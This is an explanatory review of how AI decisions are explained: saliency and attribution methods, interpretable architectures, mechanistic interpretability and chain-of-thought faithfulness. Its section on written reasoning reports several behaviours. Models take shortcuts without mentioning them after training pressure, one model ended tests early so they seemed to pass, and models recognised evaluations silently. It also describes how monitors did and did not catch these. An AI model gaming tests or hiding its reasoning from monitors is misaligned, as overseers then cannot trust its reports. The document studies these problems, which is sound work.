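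The token's final vector is therefore a plain sum of what each patch added in each layer. The classifier that follows is linear, so it can score every patch's share separately:

score(label) = Σ over layers l, Σ over patches i, of contribution(l, i, label)

HiT divides the constant terms equally among the patches. The resulting map adds up to the label's score and requires no baseline or backward pass, and it is the calculation the model performs. Jeanneret and colleagues tested HiT on ImageNet and five specialised datasets, including ones of birds and aircraft. Its maps did better than those from recent interpretable transformers and saliency methods in tests that add or delete image regions.

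However, removing a patch can change the score by an amount different from the patch's contribution. HiT keeps softmax attention, so the attention weights sum to 1 and lowering one raises the others. Suppose a layer has three patches with attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first patch's value vector would add 3 points to the label's score at full weight and the others would add nothing, the contributions are 2, 0 and 0. If an edit to the second patch then cuts its weight to almost zero, the first patch's weight rises to 0.88 and the score rises to 2.64, even though the second patch's contribution was 0. The map divides up the score correctly for this image, but it can't be used to predict the effect of an edit.

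HiT also loses some accuracy, because it can't use a patch's neighbours to work out what the patch shows. Merging patches in blocks of 2 × 2 as the image moves through the network restores some of this context, but each block's contribution is then divided equally among its patches. Jeanneret and colleagues consider the remaining loss of accuracy a reasonable trade-off where interpretability matters most.

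### Language models trained to support explanations

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs (2026) describe how they trained Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, to support particular kinds of explanation from the start. They attribute the failures of after-the-fact explanation methods to ordinary training, which rewards only good predictions. A model trained only on complete sentences has not learned how to respond to a missing word, so when someone deletes a word to see whether it mattered, the change in the output may reflect only how the model handles unfamiliar input.

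Their definition of an inherently interpretable model has five conditions:

1. **Nativeness:** the variables that receive scores take part in computing the output.
2. **Agreement:** the scores predict how much the output will change when someone removes or edits a variable, within a stated tolerance.
3. **Validity:** training has prepared the model for those removals and edits.
4. **Interpretation:** the description that people read is an accurate account of the variable.
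5. **Coverage:** the scored variables account for at least a stated fraction of the output, and the explanation reports what is left over.

An attribution must satisfy agreement and validity to be faithful in their terms. The gradient can fail agreement, as it does for the model that returns the smaller of x and 1. The fourth condition covers misleading labels. If a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, its score may correctly predict the effect of switching it off, but the label will still hide the gender information from the reader.

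Steerling-8B meets the validity condition for missing words because it is trained on text with masked words. Training replaces random words with a mask, sometimes a few and sometimes all of them, and the model has to fill them in. A word's score is the drop in the output when a mask replaces that word.

For concepts, the model has an extra layer just before its output. This layer splits the score of each possible next word into contributions from named concepts and a remainder:

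score(word) = Σ over concepts c of contribution(c, word) + remainder(word)

Suppose the score for "goal" is 5, with 3 from "sports", 0.5 from "business" and a remainder of 1.5. The two concepts account for 70% of the score. Removing the "sports" contribution lowers the score to exactly 2, because the calculation from this layer onward is a sum. To train the layer, Madsen and colleagues needed text with concept labels, so they built a system that extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens.

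The exactness begins at the concept layer. A transformer still has to classify a text as being about sports, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand how it does this. Masking doesn't solve the problem of joint effects either, because it is a form of leave-one-out.

Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. This comparison can't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance, because the models also differ in their training. Madsen and colleagues tested this effect more directly by training smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of compute. The layer made performance slightly worse, and the gap didn't grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and passed more of their output through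 them.

These results weaken the common assumption that a language model must become harder to explain as it becomes more capable. They don't yet show what would happen at the size of the strongest models. The concept layer holds 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and the prediction that it would need less than 1% in a frontier model is an extrapolation.

### Explaining the computation inside

Other critics accept opaque training but want an explanation to describe the steps inside the network. The two programs for x1·x2 agree on positive inputs, but the one that adds logarithms fails at (−2, −1) because negative numbers have no real logarithms. Someone who had read the code would have known this in advance.

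Researchers call this programme mechanistic interpretability. Its most ambitious form breaks a network into parts that people can understand and describes how those parts produce the network's behaviour. An early obstacle was that individual neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary.

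The features often look meaningful, but that doesn't show the model computes with them. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features, and that random versions match trained ones on some standard tests. They make a related objection to probes, small classifiers that predict a concept from a model's activations. A probe can detect information about a word's grammar in the activations even if the model never uses it. Both tools can therefore produce plausible but unfaithful explanations, as saliency maps can.

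Two of the largest teams have since moved away from seeking complete accounts of neural networks. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it could test directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its team had aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, which proved difficult. It now prioritizes work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model behaved badly in a particular incident. Finding the internal cause of one action is still local explanation, but it doesn't require a map of the whole network.

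Some newer tools for studying a model's internals reuse methods first applied to its inputs. The Jacobian lens reads concepts from a model's middle layers using Jacobians averaged over many text positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by sorting activations into clusters and mostly discarding the clusters that gave poor readings. Their version also uses layer-wise relevance propagation in the backward pass. They present the work as preliminary, but it suggests that the choice between studying inputs and studying internals is less stark than critics imply.

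Another tool translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One describes a vector of activations in words, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description. When they used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a prompt as a test, although the model's output didn't mention this.

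According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, such signs exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, a threshold close to the 4% noise level in ordinary use. Experiments provide better evidence. When researchers made the tests more realistic or altered the relevant activations, the signs changed as predicted. Rebuilding a vector from its description shows that the description contains much of the vector's information, but only interventions like these can show whether the description tracks something that affects the model. Lindsey reports that Anthropic uses tools of this kind in its monitoring but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

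In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes that the ambitious programme failed because networks are tangled, and argues that poor tools and faults in early network designs made neurons look more tangled than they are. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one old image network were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These estimates are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be for researchers to ignore it.

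Some practical results support the same conclusion. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in models. But a list of neurons and what each one does is only a start on explaining one decision, because someone still has to work out which neurons mattered for that input and how they combined.

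### A model's own written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working in readable text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An image classifier can't do this, but a language model used for the same decision could. Madsen and colleagues object to treating this text as an explanation because nothing in ordinary training ensures that it reflects the model's computation, so a model can write a convincing reason that had no part in its answer.

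Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this. Researchers added a hint about the answer to a question and looked for cases in which the model changed its answer to match. The hint had clearly affected those answers, so a faithful account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

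Training can make the text less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the written reasoning. A shortcut here is a solution that scores well without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

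| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was getting better while it was getting worse. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, so the penalty is the likely cause. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the first run to illustrate why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

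Even at the end of that run, the model's text mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so it was still useful for catching them. Naru News describes a 2025 OpenAI experiment in which a model ended software tests early so that they appeared to pass. A monitor given only the model's actions caught 60% of cases, and one also given its reasoning caught 95%. A mention of a trick is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the lack of one isn't evidence that the model did nothing wrong.

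It is unclear how long the text will remain this useful. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, which makes deliberate concealment harder. Cheng points to Gemini 3.1 Pro as an exception with very strong control. Models may also need to write less down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models do more of their reasoning outside the text, even an honest summary explains less of how they reached an answer.

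### What defenders of outside methods reply

The defenders first argue, on practical grounds, that most models in use were not built to be explained and that the people affected by them can't wait for replacements. HiT and Steerling-8B don't help a hospital that has already bought a classifier, and an auditor without access to the weights can't study the internals.

Methods that work from outside the model can also find real errors. For example, the sufficient reasons that La Malfa and colleagues computed exposed a misread double negation and a decision that depended on a person's name. Similarly, in Anthropic's test of written reasoning, researchers changed the input, saw the answer change, and so found an influence that the model's own account usually left out.

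Madsen and colleagues accept that after-the-fact methods can succeed in principle. Their deeper objection is that training could have produced many equally accurate models, whose explanations for the same input may contradict one another. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats an explanation as a fact about the world, but it matters less to a rejected loan applicant, who needs to know only about the model that made the decision.

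But finding errors is easier than showing that there are none. If changing only the name in one input flips the label, that proves the classifier relies on the name, but proving that it never does requires a verifier. The practical reply also assumes that the black box has no good substitute. In Broward County, three readable rules predicted as well as the secret score, so a court that keeps the score can't defend it by saying that outside methods sometimes catch its mistakes.

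## Whether saliency scores reflect the trained model

An outside method can catch a model's mistakes only if its results depend on that model, and an attractive saliency map doesn't show that they do. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared maps from several methods with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in an image. The edge detector used neither the network nor its training data, but its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. Someone who sees a bird's outline highlighted may think the network recognised the bird by its shape, even though the same outline might appear for any network.

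### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for this problem. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and computes a new map after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so if its map matches the trained network's map, the map can't show what the trained network learned.

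They ran this test on Inception v3, a convolutional network for photos, and on smaller networks for images of digits and clothes. Gradient maps changed when layers were randomized, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap by weighting a late layer's activations by their gradients. Guided backpropagation failed the test because its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were random. This method computes a gradient but resets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, which gives cleaner pictures.

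With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the bird's shape remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

This happens because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose an image has three pixels with values 2, 0 and 1, and a linear model gives them weights of 1, 4 and 1. Gradient times input scores them 2, 0 and 1. If random weights of −1, −3 and 1 replace the original ones, the scores become −2, 0 and 1. If the signs are ignored, the two maps are identical, even though the models are very different. The effect is strongest for images such as handwritten digits, whose background pixels are all 0.

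The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. The labels no longer depend on the images, so the network has to memorise them. The networks in the study reproduced the shuffled labels for more than 95% of their training images but could only guess on new ones. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. An explanation that stays the same afterwards can't have reflected how scans relate to diagnoses. Gradient maps changed considerably in this test as well. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit, and Integrated Gradients still showed the digit's shape, though many of its values changed sign. An analyst could easily have mistaken either map for a real explanation.

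### The tests depend on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the images used may explain why a saliency method produces similar maps for a trained network and a random one. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so both networks respond mostly to it. Their maps can then match even if the saliency method works perfectly. Ordinary photos with one large object in the centre may have the same problem.

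In their terms, the task is a confounder, since it determines both what the trained model learned and which images the researchers use for the test. They therefore define the effect of training on the map S for an image x as an average over all the tasks t that the image could belong to:

effect(x) = Σₜ P(t | x) · [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)]

Here Mₜ is the model trained on task t and M′ is a random model. The 2018 experiments covered only standard tasks, where the bracketed difference can be close to zero for reasons unrelated to the method.

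Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on other parts of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from half ones. In another, some digits had a rectangle or circle next to them, and one network learned to identify the digit and another the added shape. Each was right 99% of the time. A third task paired two photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first kind of object determined the label. In all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. In the tasks with two objects, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the object that determined the label.

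They conclude that the randomization test is sound in principle but may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since both methods pass on suitable tasks. Their evidence is mainly example maps that readers have to compare by eye, the kind of judgement Adebayo and colleagues warned against, but it does show that guided backpropagation can depend on training. The older result still matters to someone with an ordinary photo, because if the trained and random networks give the same map for that photo, the map contains no evidence of what the network learned, whatever the reason for the match.

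Both studies used convolutional networks and are now mainly of historical interest, but the test is still used as a minimum requirement. Nishankar and colleagues, for example, report that HiLRP's maps for image transformers depend on the learned weights. Passing the test shows only that the scores depend on the model in some way, and a method could pass and still give high scores to the wrong pixels.

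### Removal tests

Most researchers therefore test scores against the model's behaviour. In a deletion test, they remove the parts of the input one after another, starting with the highest score, and record the output. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the highest-scoring parts first. For text, researchers often make a single cut instead and calculate two numbers:

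comprehensiveness = f(whole text) − f(text without the top words)

sufficiency = f(whole text) − f(top words alone)

Suppose a model gives a comment a 0.88 probability of being offensive, 0.30 without the two highest-scoring words, and 0.80 with only those two. Comprehensiveness is the drop from removing the two words, 0.58, and sufficiency is the drop from keeping only them, 0.08. The prediction therefore depended heavily on these two words, which were nearly enough to produce it on their own.

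These tests must replace the removed part with something, so they require the same choice of baseline as the saliency methods. Take the model x1·x2 at (2, 1). If removing an input means setting it to 0, the output drops to 0 whichever input is removed first, so every ranking gets the same result. If it means setting the input to 0.5, removing x1 first leaves an output of 0.5 and removing x2 first leaves 1. A method that ranks x1 first then scores better than the gradient, which ranks x2 first.

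A more common objection, which Madsen and colleagues raised about deleted words, is that the output may drop because the input is unfamiliar and not because the evidence is gone. The objection applies equally to photos with grey holes. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, accept that it also applies to their own removal tests, which blank out word embeddings.

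Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a chosen share of each image's highest-scoring pixels with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new network on the altered images.
4. Measure how much accuracy has fallen compared with the original network.

The new network has seen thousands of images with holes, so unfamiliarity can no longer explain a drop in accuracy. But the result describes a different network. Suppose the original recognises dogs only by their ears, and a faithful map marks the ears. With the ears gone, the new network can learn to recognise dogs by their tails and be just as accurate, so the faithful map scores badly. The holes can also reveal the label, because a dog-shaped hole shows that there was a dog. ROAR measures how much information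 about the label the removed pixels held, not how much the original model used them.

It also requires training a new network for every method and every share of pixels. Training the original model on masked inputs, as Guide Labs did with Steerling-8B, avoids both problems but does not help with models that already exist.

### Thirteen methods on eight image networks

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison for images. They applied 13 saliency methods to eight networks, using the same 1,000 photos from ImageNet-S, a dataset that includes an exact outline of the main object in each photo. Two of the networks were ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, the standard image transformer. The other six were newer designs, including Swin, which restricts attention to small windows, and two sizes of EfficientViT,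 which replaces softmax attention with a linear formula that needs less computation.

One of their measures, the Pointing Game, counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. The objects are so large and central that a random pixel falls inside the box 61% of the time. A stricter measure is the share of the total score that falls within the object's exact outline, which is 18% for a random map. The table gives both measures for four of the methods. VarGrad adds noise to the image many times and scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies, and Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM with more complicated weights.

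| Pointing Game / share inside the outline | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.66 / 0.38 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.30 |

A method's rank on one network is a poor predictor of its rank on another. The Pointing Game rankings of two networks had an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17. Grad-CAM came first on several networks and last on EfficientViT-B2. The rankings also depend on the measure. Grad-CAM had a perfect Pointing Game result on Swin, but about half of its saliency score lay outside the object. By the stricter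 measure, VarGrad equaled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

Neither measure tests faithfulness directly. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map should highlight the water, and it would score poorly on both measures. Stability has a similar weakness, because a map that depended on neither the photo nor the network would not change at all. Attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16 when the researchers changed the photos slightly, but its maps were nearly flat.

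Stability does help expose broken methods. Grad-CAM++ divides by a quantity that can approach zero when every patch attends to every other patch. In a closer check of 100 photos on ViT-B/16, slight changes to one photo altered its map so much that its instability score was 523, against a median of about 2. On MaxViT, another of the newer designs, Grad-CAM++ gave no usable map for 78 of the 100 photos.

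### A faithfulness score that doesn't separate the methods

The benchmark measured faithfulness in two ways. The first, Faithfulness Correlation, is one of the most common measures in the field. It replaces a random set of pixels, records how far the output drops, and repeats this with other random sets. It then calculates the correlation between these drops and the total saliency scores of the replaced pixels, so a faithful map should score close to 1.

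All of the averages were close to 0, ranging from −0.072 to 0.085, while the results for individual photos typically varied by about 0.23. A statistical test found no evidence that any method ranked consistently higher than the others across the eight networks (p = 0.57). Nishankar and colleagues report the same range in their HiLRP paper, where they compare 14 earlier methods on 10 networks and call the measure indistinguishable from noise. They attribute this to modern image transformers being so robust that hiding an important region hardly changes the output, which leaves the measure with nothing to detect. The benchmark's settings may also be partly responsible, because each replacement covered only 224 features, less than half a percent of the photo, and there were only 20 replacements per photo.

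The two papers don't count as independent confirmation, because they share a lead author and most of their Pointing Game results for the same networks are identical to two decimal places. They also report different numbers of photos, which affects how to read the range. The benchmark reports using 1,000, which would make each average accurate to about 0.007, so an average of 0.085 would be small but real. The HiLRP paper reports 100 for its full comparison, which would make each average accurate only to about 0.023, so one or two averages that large among more than 100 would be much less remarkable. In either case, the result for a single photo is useless, and the measure gives no stable ranking of methods.

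The benchmark's second measure removes pixels in order of their scores and checks whether higher-scoring groups cause larger drops. It came closer to separating the methods, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing five measures (p = 0.055). They consider this inconclusive because eight networks are too few to detect small differences. Grad-CAM looked moderately faithful on ResNet-50 (0.229) but slightly worse than random scoring on MaxViT (−0.093).

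AttnLRP's results show how much a method's ranking can depend on the details of the test. It came first in its developers' deletion test, but seventh of 13 on ViT-B/16 by the benchmark's second measure, with a score of −0.025. One likely reason is that the benchmark drops the sign of every score before testing, so a pixel that counted strongly against the label ranks as high as one that counted strongly for it. Methods that keep negative evidence lose important information this way. In the 2018 experiments, the sign was also the part of an Integrated Gradients map that most clearly depended on training.

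### No earlier method works on every image transformer

The HiLRP paper's main finding is that none of the 14 earlier methods is reliable on every family of image transformer. Attention rollout can't run on most of the newer designs because those designs have no classification token. Gradient methods run on all of them, but their Pointing Game results differ by as much as 0.3 between networks. Grad-CAM does well except on EfficientViT.

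The two papers disagree about why Grad-CAM fails there. According to the HiLRP paper, linear attention leaves no final grid of features for Grad-CAM to read. The benchmark paper reports a 7 × 7 grid, the same size as Swin's, but with activity spread much more evenly across it, which could put the peak in the wrong place. The second explanation is better supported because the researchers checked the grid's dimensions and measured the spread, though only on 20 photos.

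HiLRP had the highest average score in the Pointing Game, and its scores varied least between networks. But its developers found that the photos are too easy for these results to mean much. A blurry spot in the centre of every photo, drawn without using the photo or the network, scored better than all the explanation methods on two other measures of location. On the standard ViT-B, HiLRP scored 0.70, well below Grad-CAM's 0.93.

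They therefore prefer to check whether a method's scores agree with Shapley values, which they estimated for segments of 50 photos. Rank correlations with those values were:

| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| SmoothGrad (average gradient over noisy copies) | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
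| Gradient | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

Each figure is accurate to about 0.06, so HiLRP and Grad-CAM are tied on Swin, and only the gap on EfficientViT is clear. That gap is good evidence that Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT, but weaker evidence that HiLRP is faithful, because Shapley values also depend on what replaces the hidden segments, and a correlation of 0.42 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

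### Leave-one-out against deletion in BERT

For text, You and colleagues compared AttnLRP and fixed attention with other methods too, and they also ran the deletion test on leave-one-out itself. The deletion score is again the gap between the two removal curves, so higher is better. Scores on the short reviews aren't comparable with scores on the long ones.

| Method | Short reviews: correlation with leave-one-out | Short reviews: deletion score | Long reviews: correlation with leave-one-out | Long reviews: deletion score |
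|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Relevance propagation with fixed attention | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On the short reviews, AttnLRP was better at finding the words whose removal does the most damage, while fixed attention was better at finding words that hardly matter. On the long reviews, fixed attention also had the better deletion score.

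Leave-one-out, the reference, itself does badly in the deletion test, with less than half the score of either variant on long reviews. A long review usually makes the same point several times, so removing any one word, as leave-one-out does, changes little, while removing 20 related words, as the deletion test does, changes a lot. A low correlation with leave-one-out is therefore not enough to show that a method is unfaithful, particularly for long texts.

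You et al. switched off AttnLRP's softmax rule in one layer of BERT at a time. On short reviews, agreement with leave-one-out improved most around layers 6 and 10 of 12. They suggest that the rule's linear approximation becomes inaccurate when several attention scores are large and similar. The weights then look flat and small changes reveal little, but removing one of the words could have a large effect.

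### Keeping the same amount of text

Huang and Chan found a simpler fault in a pair of recent tests for language models. These tests keep or remove each word with a probability equal to its score, so researchers don't have to choose a cut-off. Sufficiency measures how well the output is preserved when high-scoring words are likely to be kept, and comprehensiveness measures how much it changes when they are likely to be removed. Higher values are better for both, unlike in the formulas above.

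A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text, so the model's output changes less. On film reviews with the language model Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, most gradient-based methods kept about 20, and one method kept 8. As a result, random scores got 0.132 for sufficiency, better than every established method in the comparison.

Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 1.1 of three words on average. With α = 0.5, the scores become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep 1.6 words on average, and the words' order of importance stays the same. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and combine the results.

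They compared nine sets of scores, including random ones, on five datasets with the models Llama and Mistral. When retention was equal, every real method beat random scores for sufficiency on average, but no method clearly led. For comprehensiveness, their own method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest average on both models. It combines gradients with attention, much like the relevancy method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf. However, Grad-ELLM beat random scores by only 0.520 to 0.499 on one model, and three established methods did slightly worse than random on the other.

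The ranking isn't stable here either. In an ordinary insertion test, Grad-ELLM ranked seventh of nine on both models, ahead of only random scores and one other method. When Huang and Chan kept the model's attention fixed at its original values during the removals, Grad-ELLM ranked first for comprehensiveness on only one of the two models. On a larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama, raw attention, which many researchers have dismissed as an explanation, ranked first for sufficiency and a close second for comprehensiveness.

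Grad-ELLM's lead also calls for some caution, because Huang and Chan chose how many layers it uses separately for each dataset and model, based on the same scores they then used to compare it with other methods. They ran most of the other methods with default settings.

In the reported experiments, the methods outperformed random scores only when more than about half of the text remained. Either the models need a lot of context to do the task, or the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the second would be a fault of the methods.

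### Models with known reasons

In nearly all of these tests, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Researchers compare one imperfect measure with another, and when the rankings differ, the data don't show which one to believe. A better test would use models whose reasons for a decision are known because someone deliberately built those reasons in.

Yona and Greenfeld's two-object tasks are an early example. In one, a network can name the digit 99% of the time only if it looks at the digit, so a map that highlights the rectangle is wrong. The task with paired photos is less conclusive because the network reached only 77% accuracy and could have used something else. According to Nishankar and colleagues, larger benchmarks with artificial images cover convolutional networks and at most the standard image transformer, not the newer designs on which saliency methods fail most often.

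For text, researchers could make one unusual word decide the label, for example by training a classifier on reviews labeled positive whenever they contain "umbrella". They would then need to confirm on new reviews that adding or deleting the word flips the prediction, because the network may have learned a different cue from the one they intended. If it does flip, a faithful saliency map should assign nearly all the importance to "umbrella".

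Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, come closest to this, although they scored features inside the language model GPT-2 Small rather than words in its input. They made 100 pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit, which either added a clause with a clear sentiment or deleted the only emotional word. They then tested whether saliency scores could identify the internal features that the edit had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the methods scored 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions. If this also holds for input words, saliency scores will be better at showing what a word contributes than at showing that a missing word made the difference.

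The same experiments undermine a common reason for trusting a map, which is agreement between methods. Scores from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. But when Xie and Al-Moubayed changed the features one at a time and measured the effect on GPT-2's output, the scores correlated with the size of the effect at 0.28 at most. Part of the gap may come from the experiments' design, because the scores explained a small classifier that read GPT-2's activations, while the measured effects were on GPT-2's choice between "wonderful" and "awful".

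An experiment with planted reasons can show that a method credits an input that doesn't affect the model's output, or misses one that does. But even a perfect experiment can't show how to divide credit between inputs that act together. That division is a matter of choice, even for a function as simple as x1·x2.

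## Whether one explanation says anything about other inputs

People usually use attribution scores to guess how the model would respond to a different input. A doctor who sees a high SHAP score for a patient's blood pressure may conclude that treating it would lower the predicted risk, and a loan applicant may read a high score for income as advice to earn more.

Neither conclusion follows from the score. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both assign scores of (1, 1) to the model x1·x2 at the input (2, 1). They assign the same scores to the model x1·(2.5 − x1) + x2, and both models output 2 there. But raising x1 to 2.1 raises the first model's output to 2.1 and lowers the second's to 1.84. Someone who knows only the output and the scores can't tell whether raising x1 would raise or lower the output.

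### Different models with the same score

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem can arise at any input for every complete and linear method. Completeness here uses the model's average output over the baseline distribution as the baseline output. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both requirements.

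Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases, within a distance δ of its current value. A test is any rule that turns the scores into an answer, possibly with the help of a coin. Its specificity is the probability that it correctly answers "rises", and its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly answers "falls", each for the model on which the test does worst. According to the theorem,

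specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and a rule that always answers "rises" scores 1 + 0 = 1, both without using any information about the model. The same limit applies to other pairs of behaviours, such as reacting to a feature and ignoring it.

The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the baseline must give some weight to values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. A single training example or an all-black baseline image outside that neighbourhood is enough. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that show either behaviour near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately sized ReLU networks can represent such functions. Linear models can't, and for them the scores do reveal the behaviour.

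A model with a single input is enough to follow the proof. Let x = 0.1, and let the baseline be uniform between −1 and 1. With only one feature, completeness fixes its score at f(0.1) minus the average of f over the baseline:

- f(x) = x has an output of 0.1 and an average of 0, so the score is 0.1.
- f(x) = −x − 0.6186x² has an output of −0.106 and an average of −0.206, so the score is again 0.1.

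f(x) = x rises and the other function falls throughout the range from −0.1 to 0.3. Functions can also behave identically near the input and get different scores. Suppose a function equals x up to 0.3 and then continues as a straight line with a different slope. With a slope of 1.82, the average is 0.1 and the score is 0, and with a slope of −6.35 the score is 1.

The general proof uses the same adjustment. Bilodeau and colleagues fix any behaviour near the input, then adjust the slope of a straight line outside the neighbourhood to give the score the value they want. With several features, linearity lets them treat each one separately. They can therefore build two models that have any two behaviours near the input but the same score. A test based on the score returns "falls" with the same probability h for both models, so its specificity is at most 1 − h and its sensitivity at most h.

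The score fails because it partly measures what the model does at the baseline, far from the input. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a practical case, an analysis of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues computed Shapley values for the trials' eligibility rules. Liu and colleagues concluded that rules with values near zero had no effect on their measure of survival. A value near zero doesn't support that conclusion without further assumptions about the model.

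Such failures need not be rare, even among simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider functions of the form a·x² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the score has the wrong sign for at least 28% of these functions if the baseline has a mean of 0 and an average square between 0.5 and 1. For example, if a = 1 and the average square is 0.6, the output is rising at x = 1 but the score is −0.6.

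One response is to give up completeness, which *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls overly restrictive. The paper keeps only linearity. The theorem no longer applies to methods built this way, but this doesn't guarantee that their scores predict anything.

### Recourse and spurious features in trained networks

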